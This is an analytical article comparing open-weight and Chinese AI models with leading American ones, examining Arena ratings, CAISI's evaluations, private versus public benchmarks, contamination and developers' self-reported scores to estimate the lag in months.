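A percentage of an Arena rating has no meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, every predicted win rate would stay the same, but the 3.4% gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 would become 2.0%. The win rate is a better measure of the gap. Voters would be expected to prefer Claude Opus 4.6 about 57 times out of 100.

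Converting a rating gap into months also requires knowing how fast the top rating rises. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 49-point gap is a lag of about six and a half months, and a 39-point gap is about five. From early 2023 to February 2025, the top rating rose only about four points a month, so 49 points would have been about a year. These conversions are rough, but they show that a gap of only 3.4% can correspond to a lag of half a year or more.

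### What the votes measure

Voters bring their own requests, so there is no fixed list of questions that a model could have seen in training. Their votes also reflect qualities that matter to users but that exams don't measure, such as whether an answer is clear or pleasant to read. But voters often cannot check a difficult answer, so a confident wrong answer can win. Length and formatting also influence votes. The ratings in Stanford's report include a statistical adjustment for style, but it can only correct for the features it measures.

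Easy requests also make the gap look smaller. Suppose two-thirds of requests are easy enough that both models answer them equally well, and the stronger model wins 71% of the rest. Its overall win rate is then 57%, the same as Claude Opus 4.6's expected rate against GLM-5. On the hard requests alone, the gap would be about 156 points instead of 49.

The gap varies with the task. On Arena's coding board, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,567 points and GLM-5 scored 1,449, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That 118-point lead gives Claude an expected win rate of 66%. But in July 2026 Kimi K3 ranked first on Arena's board for building web pages, ahead of Fable 5, as scaling01 notes, so the best open-weight model had no lag on that measure.

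The best-known criticism of Arena comes from a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, which Stanford HAI summarises. They argue that developers can privately test several variants of a model on the site and release only the best performer, whose rating may then be partly due to luck. They also argue that some developers get more of Arena's data than others, and find that training on such data improves results on Arena-style tests. Arena disputed the paper, replying that every developer may submit as many models as it likes and that one developer's decision to test more variants is not unfair to the rest.

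That reply addresses fairness between developers, but not how much a high rating reflects practice at pleasing Arena's voters. The effect on the open–closed gap is uncertain. If closed developers test more variants and receive more data, Arena's ratings make the gap look wider than it is. But Meta drew the most criticism in 2025, over specialised variants of its open-weight Llama 4, though it disputed some of the claims.

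## The US government's tests of Chinese models

The US government tests Chinese AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about six months behind. On Artificial Analysis's index, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

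CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, but both of these Chinese models are also open-weight.

### The evaluations of 2025

CAISI's earlier evaluations gave scores but no lag in months. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. In November it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time, though only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. The table shows some of CAISI's published scores, in percent.

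| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge questions | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. That percentage is relative to V3.1's total. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1, a difference of 12 percentage points in their scores. On knowledge questions, the two models scored almost the same.

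A single lag would also have been hard to give because the results varied by benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was more than five months behind Anthropic's Opus 4, released that May. On SMT 2025, it beat every American model in the comparison, so it had no measurable lag. Calculating one lag for the whole model requires a way to combine such results, which CAISI introduced in 2026.

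### One rating from many tasks

CAISI uses item response theory, but in a simpler form than the one that Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out for the Capabilities Index. It leaves out the slope and works with single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

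The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two AI models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The difficulty, δ, cancels out, so the ratio is the same for easy and hard tasks.

CAISI then rescales θ so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, as on Arena's scale. A 200-point lead multiplies the odds by about three, and one unit of θ is about 174 points.

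Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because it distinguishes tasks only by difficulty. Its main attraction is that if two AI models attempt the same tasks, their ratings depend only on how many each solves, a property that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* calls the sufficiency of sum scores. A model that solves only the easy half of the tasks gets the same rating as one that solves only the hard half. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

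In its May 2026 evaluation, however, CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains and to each benchmark within a domain, so some tasks counted for more than others. If every task counted equally, the software tasks would far outweigh the mathematics, because SWE-bench Verified has 489 tasks and OTIS-AIME 2025, a mathematics test, has 30. Software engineering had two current benchmarks and mathematics had three, so one OTIS-AIME problem counted for about as much as 11 SWE-bench problems.

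These weights are exact only if the nine current benchmarks are the whole test. The fit included 16 benchmarks, some of them older benchmarks that the newest models may not have been tested on. CAISI doesn't explain in its short description how the weights work when a model has no result for a benchmark.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, a week after the model's release. It rated V4 at 800, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. It rated Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260.

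V4 is therefore 460 points below GPT-5.5. Since 10^(460/400) is about 14, its odds of solving any given task are about one-fourteenth of GPT-5.5's. This doesn't mean V4 is 14 times less likely to solve the task, as these probabilities from CAISI's formula show.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 96% | 87% |
| Medium | 90% | 67% | 39% |
| Hard | 50% | 18% | 7% |

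V4 would solve most of the easy tasks and few of the hard ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of all three kinds of task, the three models would average 80%, 60% and 44%. They actually scored 78%, 60% and 44% on PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in another programming language. The 14-fold difference in odds is therefore compatible with much smaller differences in benchmark scores.

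The eight-month lag measures the time between the releases of models with similar performance. CAISI found that V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. On CAISI's chart of the best American and Chinese models over time, the American models also tend to lead by about eight months. The 460-point gap depends much more on the date of the comparison, because GPT-5.5 came out only one day before V4.

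If GPT-5's rating was also about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, V4's interval of 28 points either way is only about half a month. But that precision is misleading, because the interval does not seem to account for the choice of benchmarks.

Other estimates from around the same time were similar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* judged V4 consistent with an American lead of about seven months, though it seems to cite earlier estimates rather than make a new one. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a lag of three to six months. The best independent support comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which V4 later scored 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI uses a different statistical model and a wider, though overlapping, set of benchmarks, so CAISI's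 method probably doesn't explain the match with GPT-5.

### GLM-5.2 and a changed set of tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, concludes that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the lag was about six months.

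The scores give little support for the conclusion that Chinese models had gained two months on American ones. GLM-5.2 and V4 are within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks where both have scores.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 |
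| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 73.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 |

CAISI matched DeepSeek's V4 with an American model released in August and GLM-5.2 with one released in December. If these matches are right, GLM-5.2 was four months ahead of V4 as measured by American release dates, although it came out less than two months after V4.

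Part of the explanation may be that GLM-5.2 is better at hacking tasks, but CAISI also changed the tests. In July it dropped abstract reasoning, whose only benchmark was ARC-AGI-2, leaving four domains instead of five. It also added a second hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, for which V4 has no score. CAISI didn't mention weights in the July report, but if it still weighted the domains equally, each counted for a quarter of the total instead of a fifth.

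The table leaves out the overall ratings, so readers can't work out how much each change contributed. Comparing V4 and GLM-5.2 on the same July scale would show the progress between them better than subtracting six months from eight.

The GLM-5.2 report seems to be CAISI's latest general assessment of a Chinese model. CAISI and the UK's AISI published a joint study of Kimi K3 on 23 July, but it covered only cyber capabilities, as did CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cite the GLM-5.3 assessment alongside their own tests at Anthropic. By late November, the leading Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. CAISI's six-month figure is therefore an estimate for June,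 and is little direct evidence of the lag at the end of the year.

### How much depends on a few tests

Two of the five domains in the May evaluation, cyber and abstract reasoning, had only one current benchmark each. The following table averages the published scores within each domain, then across the five domains.

| Domain | Current benchmarks | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
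| Cyber | 1 | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | 2 | 59% | 70% | 80% |
| Natural sciences | 2 | 82% | 82% | 88% |
| Abstract reasoning | 1 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | 3 | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Average of domains | | 63% | 71% | 83% |

V4 matches Opus 4.6 in the sciences and slightly beats it in mathematics, so its entire deficit comes from the other three domains. This pattern fits poorly with the one-parameter model, which gives Opus 4.6 an advantage on every task. Small reversals can be luck, but V4 scores higher on all three mathematics tests, and the differences between domains look too large to be chance. V4 seems to be stronger at some kinds of task than at others, which a single rating cannot show.

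The weights therefore matter, but the domains influence the rating less equally than the stated weights suggest. A gain of 100 rating points raises a model's chance of success from 50% to 64% on a harder task, but only from 96% to 98% on an easier one. When most mathematics scores are above 90%, large differences in ability change those scores only slightly, so a model's rating depends mainly on cyber, software and abstract reasoning, where V4 is weakest.

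That may be fair, since saturated tests cannot separate the leading models, but it means the eight-month figure describes some capabilities much better than others.

Another problem is that V4's cyber score is an estimate. CAISI ran only some of the 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used its statistical model to estimate the score on the whole set. CAISI gives no margin of error, and two months later the GLM-5.2 report still listed the score as 32%.

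Estimating missing scores is a normal use of item response theory, but Stanford AIMS Lab warns that scores in tables of AI results are often not missing at random and that the statistical method has to account for this. The estimates could be wrong if the challenges are poorly chosen or a model has unusual strengths.

The objection is valid, but the effect on the overall rating is probably modest. If V4's true score were 42% instead of 32%, its average across the five domains would rise by two percentage points. V4 and Opus 4.6 are almost eight percentage points apart on that average and 199 points apart in rating, so two percentage points would correspond to about 50 rating points. That would shorten the eight-month lag by about one month. The error would be smaller if CAISI fitted the rating directly to the challenges that V4 attempted and used the estimate only to fill the table, which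 it may have done.

### What outsiders can check

Two of the nine benchmarks, accounting for 30% of the rating by the stated weights, were not public. CAISI built PortBench and keeps its tasks private, while the ARC Prize Foundation controls the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used. Keeping the tasks private prevents developers from training on them, but it also means outsiders can't check for faulty questions or repeat the test.

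With both benchmarks removed, V4 averages 71% across the remaining four domains and Opus 4.6 averages 75%, which reduces the difference from almost eight percentage points to four. Removing the cyber benchmark as well reduces it to less than one point. V4 therefore looks about as good as Opus 4.6 on the public software, science and mathematics tests, and clearly worse on the rest. Anyone who distrusts the private tests and the estimated cyber score could reasonably believe that V4 was only two or three months behind.

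V4's match with GPT-5 is also hard to reconstruct from the scores. CAISI's 2025 results for GPT-5 include four of the public benchmarks used to test V4, and V4 scored higher on all four: 74% against 63% on SWE-bench Verified, 90% against 87% on GPQA-Diamond, 97% against 92% on OTIS-AIME 2025 and 96% against 92% on SMT 2025. CAISI may have changed some test settings between the two evaluations, particularly for the software tasks. Even so, for the two models to be level overall, GPT-5 must have done better on other tests, presumably in cyber, where it had been far ahead of the Chinese models of 2025. A full table of GPT-5's results and the fitted task difficulties would settle this. In May CAISI promised a more detailed account of the method.

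CAISI gives three answers to doubts about its results. The first is that it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. If that is true, it rules out the most obvious kind of cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that the set was balanced. CAISI already knew from its 2025 evaluations that Chinese models did worse at hacking and software than at knowledge questions. Committing to the set in advance also doesn't make the results comparable with those from the different set used in July.

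CAISI also ran the Chinese models on its own servers from the published weights, using the settings their developers recommended. It did not have to rely on a hosted service, where a customer cannot be sure which version of a model is running or whether the provider has altered it. Other laboratories with enough computing power can repeat the public tests the same way.

To check its setup for mistakes, CAISI reproduced the developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond for V4, and on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 for GLM-5.2. This is good evidence that the models were working properly when they answered questions, but weaker evidence for hacking and software tasks, in which a model has to use tools over many steps. Most of V4's deficit against Opus 4.6 was outside the sciences and mathematics, so the setup for tool use mattered more, and reproducing a developer's score on a tool-using benchmark would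 have been more convincing.

### The tester's national interest

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which openly wants American companies to stay ahead. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The results were more mixed, as American models clearly led in software and hacking but the two sides were nearly equal on knowledge questions.

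The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that Artificial Analysis shows a steadier gap between the two countries than CAISI does. But CAISI and Artificial Analysis use different tests, so the disagreement alone is not evidence of bias. Epoch AI also places V4 near GPT-5, which counts against the idea that CAISI invented a long lag.

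CAISI has also published results that suit opposing political arguments. An official who wants to praise American industry would prefer a long lag, while one who wants tighter controls on China might prefer a short one. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) made the second kind of argument, saying it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in critical areas, particularly cyber. As part of its evidence, the report cited NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. NIST put that model about four months behind in cyber, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

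UK AISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tests, as CAISI did on its own cyber tests, which gives CAISI's result some outside confirmation. The two institutes work together, so this is not fully independent, but the British one has less reason to exaggerate an American lead. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes' joint study of Kimi K3 compared it with top American models without naming them, which makes the study harder to check.

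National interest is easier to see in how CAISI presented its results than in the numbers. CAISI put a chart of the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, on which V4 looked roughly equal to American models, beside a chart of tests from its own set on which V4 lagged. The full table also includes the tests on which V4 did well. CAISI's rating is supposed to use all of them, so the selective chart does not affect the eight-month estimate, but a reader who looked only at the two charts would think V4 did worse than it really did on tests DeepSeek hadn't picked.

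## Public and private benchmarks compared

DeepSeek V4 Pro was far behind the best American models on both of CAISI's private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't easily train on. Håvard Ihle, who runs a private benchmark called WeirdML, found in *How far behind are open models?* (2026) that open-weight models lag almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones.

### Starting and stopping the clock

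Ihle's study uses 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. On most of them, it sets a threshold at every five percentage points. Each datapoint is the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. The study dates each datapoint to the open-weight model's release so that thresholds only closed models have crossed don't distort the latest figures.

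In May 2026, open-weight models were eight to ten months behind the leading closed models on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones, according to smoothed curves through about 110 datapoints. Almost all the datapoints come from Epoch AI's database of benchmark results. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gives nearly the same result from July 2024 onwards.

Ihle takes the private figure to mean that the best open-weight models now perform like the best closed models of eight to ten months ago. That probably overstates the lag. The average includes a lag for every threshold that a new model is the first open-weight model to cross, even low ones that closed models crossed long before. In the invented example from the first section, the open-weight release of 1 August would count twice, at three months and at seven, for an average of five months.

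This happened with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a private test of abstract puzzles. The model's datapoint showed a lag of about ten months, but when a reader questioned it, Ihle agreed that the model itself was less than ten months behind.

The rule applies to both public and private tests, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it does matter for comparisons with other estimates. In the invented example, the average over days is also five months, so Ihle's figures are more comparable to Epoch AI's daily averages than to lags measured on release day. Epoch AI's two daily averages for early 2026 were four and six months, the same as the two ends of Ihle's range for public benchmarks.

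### One private benchmark, model by model

WeirdML tests how well models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The 2025 edition described in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* had 19 tasks. Each model did about five runs of each task, with five attempts per run. Only the best attempt in each run counted, and the model's score was the average over all tasks.

The first lag is 13 months. It runs from 13 June 2023, the date of the oldest available version of GPT-4 that could handle the test's long inputs, to July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Counting from GPT-4's original release in March 2023 would add three months.

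DeepSeek's R1 is the usual example of an open-weight model catching up fast, but whether it did depends on the benchmark. On several benchmarks, R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months after that model's release in September 2024. On WeirdML, neither R1 nor its improved version of May 2025 caught up with OpenAI's reasoning models. Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 then roughly matched DeepSeek on WeirdML but did not surpass it. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open-weight model had reached o1's level on that benchmark.

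### Missing models, luck and leaks

The clock method works properly only if each benchmark has results for every important model, but few do. If results are missing for the open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold first, the measured lag is too long. A missing closed model can make the lag look too short, because the clock starts too late.

Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model from Anthropic, reviewed the thresholds and rejected those where a missing model would probably have changed the lag a lot. Ihle overruled some of its decisions, always to include a datapoint it had rejected. The reasons are public. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so the lags at doubtful datapoints are more likely to be too long than too short.

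Testing more closed models also gives the closed side more chances to score high by luck. Suppose a model's true level is 48% and random error typically moves its score by two points. It has about a 16% chance of reaching 50%. If a benchmark tests five such closed models, there is a 58% chance that at least one reaches 50%, so that the lag is measured from too early a date. Ihle acknowledges this bias but doesn't estimate its size.

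The scores also vary in quality. The table summarizes the study's audit of where they came from, which was also written by Claude Opus 4.7.

| Benchmarks | Access | Who ran the tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | Public | Epoch AI | – |
| GSM8K, MMLU | Public | No single evaluator | Mostly developers' own scores |
| MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench, Aider Polyglot | Public | Organisers and outside contributors | Settings vary |
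| Humanity's Last Exam | Public | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Key open-weight scores are self-reported |
| WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons | Private | Their creators | – |
| FictionLiveBench | Private | fiction.live | Undocumented grading |
| FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4 | Private | Epoch AI | OpenAI has access to most problems |
| ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Private | ARC Prize Foundation | Questions pass through developers' servers |

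Only six of the 17 benchmarks, three public and three private, are free of obvious problems. The old self-reported scores on GSM8K and MMLU mainly affect the early years, so they have little effect on the 2026 figures.

The partly exposed private tests matter more. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and could in principle have used its access to the problems to improve its models' scores. To test a closed model on ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation has to send the questions to the developer's servers, whereas open-weight models can run on someone else's. If either kind of exposure raised closed models' scores, those models reached the score thresholds too early, and the lag measured on private benchmarks is too long. That lag would also be too long if outside hosts ran open-weight models incorrectly and lowered their scores.

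Developers' own scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark, may make open-weight models look better than they are, which would shorten the measured lag. So several of the known flaws exaggerate the difference between public and private tests. It's hard to say by how much, but they probably don't explain all of the difference, because WeirdML is one of the cleanly run private tests and its lags were long. Redrawing the curves from only the six clean benchmarks would help show how much of the difference remains.

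### Why private tests might show a longer lag

Developers train their models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes published test questions and sometimes the answers. Unless the developer removes these, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. This effect, called contamination, shortens the measured lag only if it raises the scores of open-weight models more than those of closed ones.

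Developers can also train for a benchmark without using its questions. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that developers can easily raise a public score by building training tasks that closely mimic the benchmark. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to look close behind. But he thinks it is naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone, and calls the models genuinely strong.

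Ihle suggests that closed developers also have more varied training data, more business customers and more feedback from real use. In that case, open-weight models would do worse on any unfamiliar task, whether or not the questions were secret. Ihle speculates that the lag on real work is therefore longer than even the private tests show.

Difficulty alone should not lengthen a lag measured in months, although another common explanation for the longer lag on private tests is that they are newer and harder. Suppose a single ability determined every score, and an open-weight model had just reached the ability of a closed model from five months earlier. The two would tie on an easy test and on a hard one, so the lag would be five months on both. The hard test might show a much wider gap in points to today's best closed model. If the lag in months also differs, then either the tests measure different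 abilities or something has distorted the scores.

The most direct way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the published ones, or to change the names and numbers in the published ones. Suppose an open-weight model scores 90% on the published questions and 80% on the new ones, while a closed model scores 90% and 88%. Familiarity with the published questions then raised the open-weight model's score by ten points and the closed model's by two, so the public test overstated the open-weight model's performance relative to the closed model's by eight points. The comparisons below don't use matched questions, so they can make an explanation more or less likely but can't confirm it or rule it out.

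### When a test is too easy

Benchmarks can saturate quickly. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026), models had effectively solved GSM8K, a test of primary-school mathematics, within 16 months of GPT-3.5's results in December 2022.

CAISI's mathematics tests had reached this point by July 2026. On the 30-problem OTIS-AIME 2025, all five models in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 scored between 97.1% and 100%, a range smaller than the value of one problem. On SMT 2025, GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview by 98% to 95%. Mythos Preview won by 80% to 42% on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, but competition mathematics alone would suggest that the gap had closed.

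Saturation distorts a lag measured in months less, because the dates on which models first reached 70% or 80% remain valid. But once models have crossed every threshold on a test, it gives no information about newer ones. The public figure for 2026 in Ihle's study therefore depends on the few public tests that still separated the leaders. If Humanity's Last Exam is one of the main ones, the figure depends partly on scores reported by the developers themselves.

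Interconnects notes that building a good benchmark now takes a lot of money and detailed knowledge of what the latest models can do. To replace saturated tests, Epoch AI suggests giving up one of the features that made the classic ones convenient, such as text-only questions, easy grading or short tasks. It thinks each change would produce tests that are far from saturated but cost more.

### PortBench and SWE-bench Verified

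People often use CAISI's two software tests to illustrate the difference between public and private benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, the public test of fixing software bugs, and 34 points behind on PortBench, the private test of rewriting programs.

It is tempting to conclude that V4 had practised for SWE-bench. The other models in CAISI's two reports make that less convincing.

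| Model | Access | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87% | 61% | 26 |
| Opus 4.6 | Closed | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 75% | 42% | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 73% | 41% | 32 |

The Chinese models V4 and GLM-5.2 score just above GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, and below Opus 4.6 on both the public test, SWE-bench, and the private one, PortBench. V4 and GPT-5.4 mini have almost the same scores on each test. If contamination had helped the Chinese models much more than the American ones, they should rank higher on SWE-bench than on PortBench. The biggest change in order is between two closed models. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-bench but loses to it by 17 on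 PortBench.

The simplest explanation is that PortBench separates these models better. Most of them solve roughly three-quarters or more of SWE-bench, which leaves little room for differences in ability to affect their scores. The same models score from 41% to 80% on PortBench.

The lag in months may therefore be the same on both tests, even though the gaps in points differ greatly. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is the oldest closed model in the table that beats V4, and it does so on both tests. V4 came out in late April, so it was at least two and a half months behind on each. Without PortBench scores for closed models from 2025, we can't tell how much longer the lag was.

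V4's public score may still be inflated. OpenAI could have trained GPT-5.4 mini for SWE-bench just as hard, and if every developer does this, the ranking won't reflect it. Besides being private, PortBench measures a different skill, gives partial credit for a partly working program, and has twice the token budget. CAISI also reached the closed models through cloud services, so PortBench's questions left CAISI's servers for those models only, though there's no evidence that anyone used them for training.

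Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored no higher than V4 on PortBench, although it is the later model. Each score has a margin of error of about five points, so GLM-5.2 could be slightly better or slightly worse than V4.

### New tests and unfamiliar subjects

If leaked questions were the main reason for short lags on public tests, the lags should be longer on new public tests, whose questions haven't had time to spread. Cloutier and colleagues give some evidence on this. For 2025 and 2026, they averaged results from four tests of AI agents, covering software, research and customer service. They preferred newer tests to limit memorisation, and ran most of the tests themselves.

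On that average, Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. Both lags are within or at the edge of Ihle's public range and well below the private one. This is evidence against leaked questions as the main cause, but not against practice on similar tasks, because a developer can start imitating a new benchmark soon after publication. The scores are also an imperfect guide to which model is more useful. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, but the analysts preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it.

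Private tests in different subjects help show whether keeping a test private by itself produces a longer lag. *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (Gradient, 2026) collects results from Vals AI, a company that runs private tests with the same setup for every model. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 74.7% on the company's combined index, against 75.1% for Fable 5 and 74.8% for Claude Opus 5. It scored 71.6% at finding answers in long credit agreements, against 71.8% for Fable 5, and ranked third out of 76 models at building web applications.

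Kimi K3 did much worse in some specialist fields. It scored 44% on a legal research test, against 55% for Opus 5. It ranked 18th of 76 at assigning medical billing codes and 33rd of 90 on a mortgage tax test, and Opus 5 came first on both.

So an open-weight model can match the leading closed models on secret questions, and the subject seems to matter at least as much as the secrecy. This fits the explanation based on training data. Developers can train a model to code by running its programs and rewarding the ones that work, but legal judgments are harder to check. Gradient argues that closed developers make up for this by paying experts, and estimates that they spend $10–15 billion a year or more. Gradient is an investment firm that backs companies built on specialist business knowledge, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

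Gradient reports that Kimi K3 got 70% right in software on a test of factual recall, but only about 38% in law, health and business. For Fable 5, it gives only an overall score of 61%. Without Fable 5's scores by subject, readers can't tell whether Kimi K3 is weak in law, health and business or whether those questions are harder for every model.

### Lags on single tests

Lags vary a lot between single tests, and a trend in one measure can be badly misleading. In mid-2026 Dborin extended a line through one series of lags and found that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. He was sceptical and repeated the calculation on 18 of Artificial Analysis's datasets. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on Raschka's index.

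The table gives lags on three tests outside cybersecurity.

| Test | Open-weight model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | Kimi K2, November 2025 | 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | More than 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 5 months, if official scoring agrees |
| Furniture assembly | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7 months |

The METR figure comes from a reader's comment on Ihle's study. According to the comment, METR gave Kimi K2 a time horizon of 58 minutes, or 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. That was about level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier, in February 2025. The comment describes this as METR's most recent evaluation of a Chinese model at the time, and METR has since changed its method, so the figure is weak evidence of the lag in late 2026.

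On ARC-AGI-2, Kimi K2.5 scored below xAI's Grok 4, released more than six months earlier. V4 seems to have done better. CAISI measured it at 46%, but CAISI averages the puzzles differently from the ARC Prize Foundation and tends to get lower scores. It gave GPT-5.5 79%, compared with an official 85%. If V4's official score were between 40% and 52%, it would match closed models from November 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, which would put it five months behind. It would also match older closed-model scores that had gone unmatched for eight or nine months. Ihle left CAISI's result out because the settings differed. Five months is less than CAISI's overall estimate of eight for V4, so a private test does not always make the lag look longer.

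For Epoch AI's furniture test, researchers assembled three pieces of IKEA furniture, sometimes wrongly on purpose, and took 60 photos along the way. A model gets a photo, the instruction manual, a tool for zooming in and a way to run code. It has to say whether there is a mistake and, if so, what is wrong and at which step. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, and open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

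The open-weight model Kimi K3 was only 4.4 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* (2026) reported, but it lagged further on Epoch AI's image-reasoning test. Epoch AI published that test two months after Kimi K3's release, so Moonshot is unlikely to have practised for it. Image reasoning seems to be a weak point of some Chinese models, which could explain the longer lag even if no questions leaked from other benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 could not take the test because they don't accept images.

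With only 60 photos, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, if each photo counts as one right or wrong answer. The leading models' scores rose by about five points a month, so the seven-month lag could easily be off by two or three months. Epoch AI itself warns that results from three pieces of furniture may not carry over to other physical tasks, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini* (2026).

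## Developers' own scores and the effect of test settings

Most companies that release an AI model publish a table of benchmark scores comparing it with its rivals. On release day, that table is often the only evidence of the model's performance. In 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot made claims about their models that implied shorter lags than most outside tests did.

| Model | Developer's claim | Outside result |
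|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Three to six months behind the frontier | Eight months behind (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding | Well below Opus 4.6 at rewriting programs (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | Ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks | 4.4 months behind at release (Epoch Capabilities Index) |

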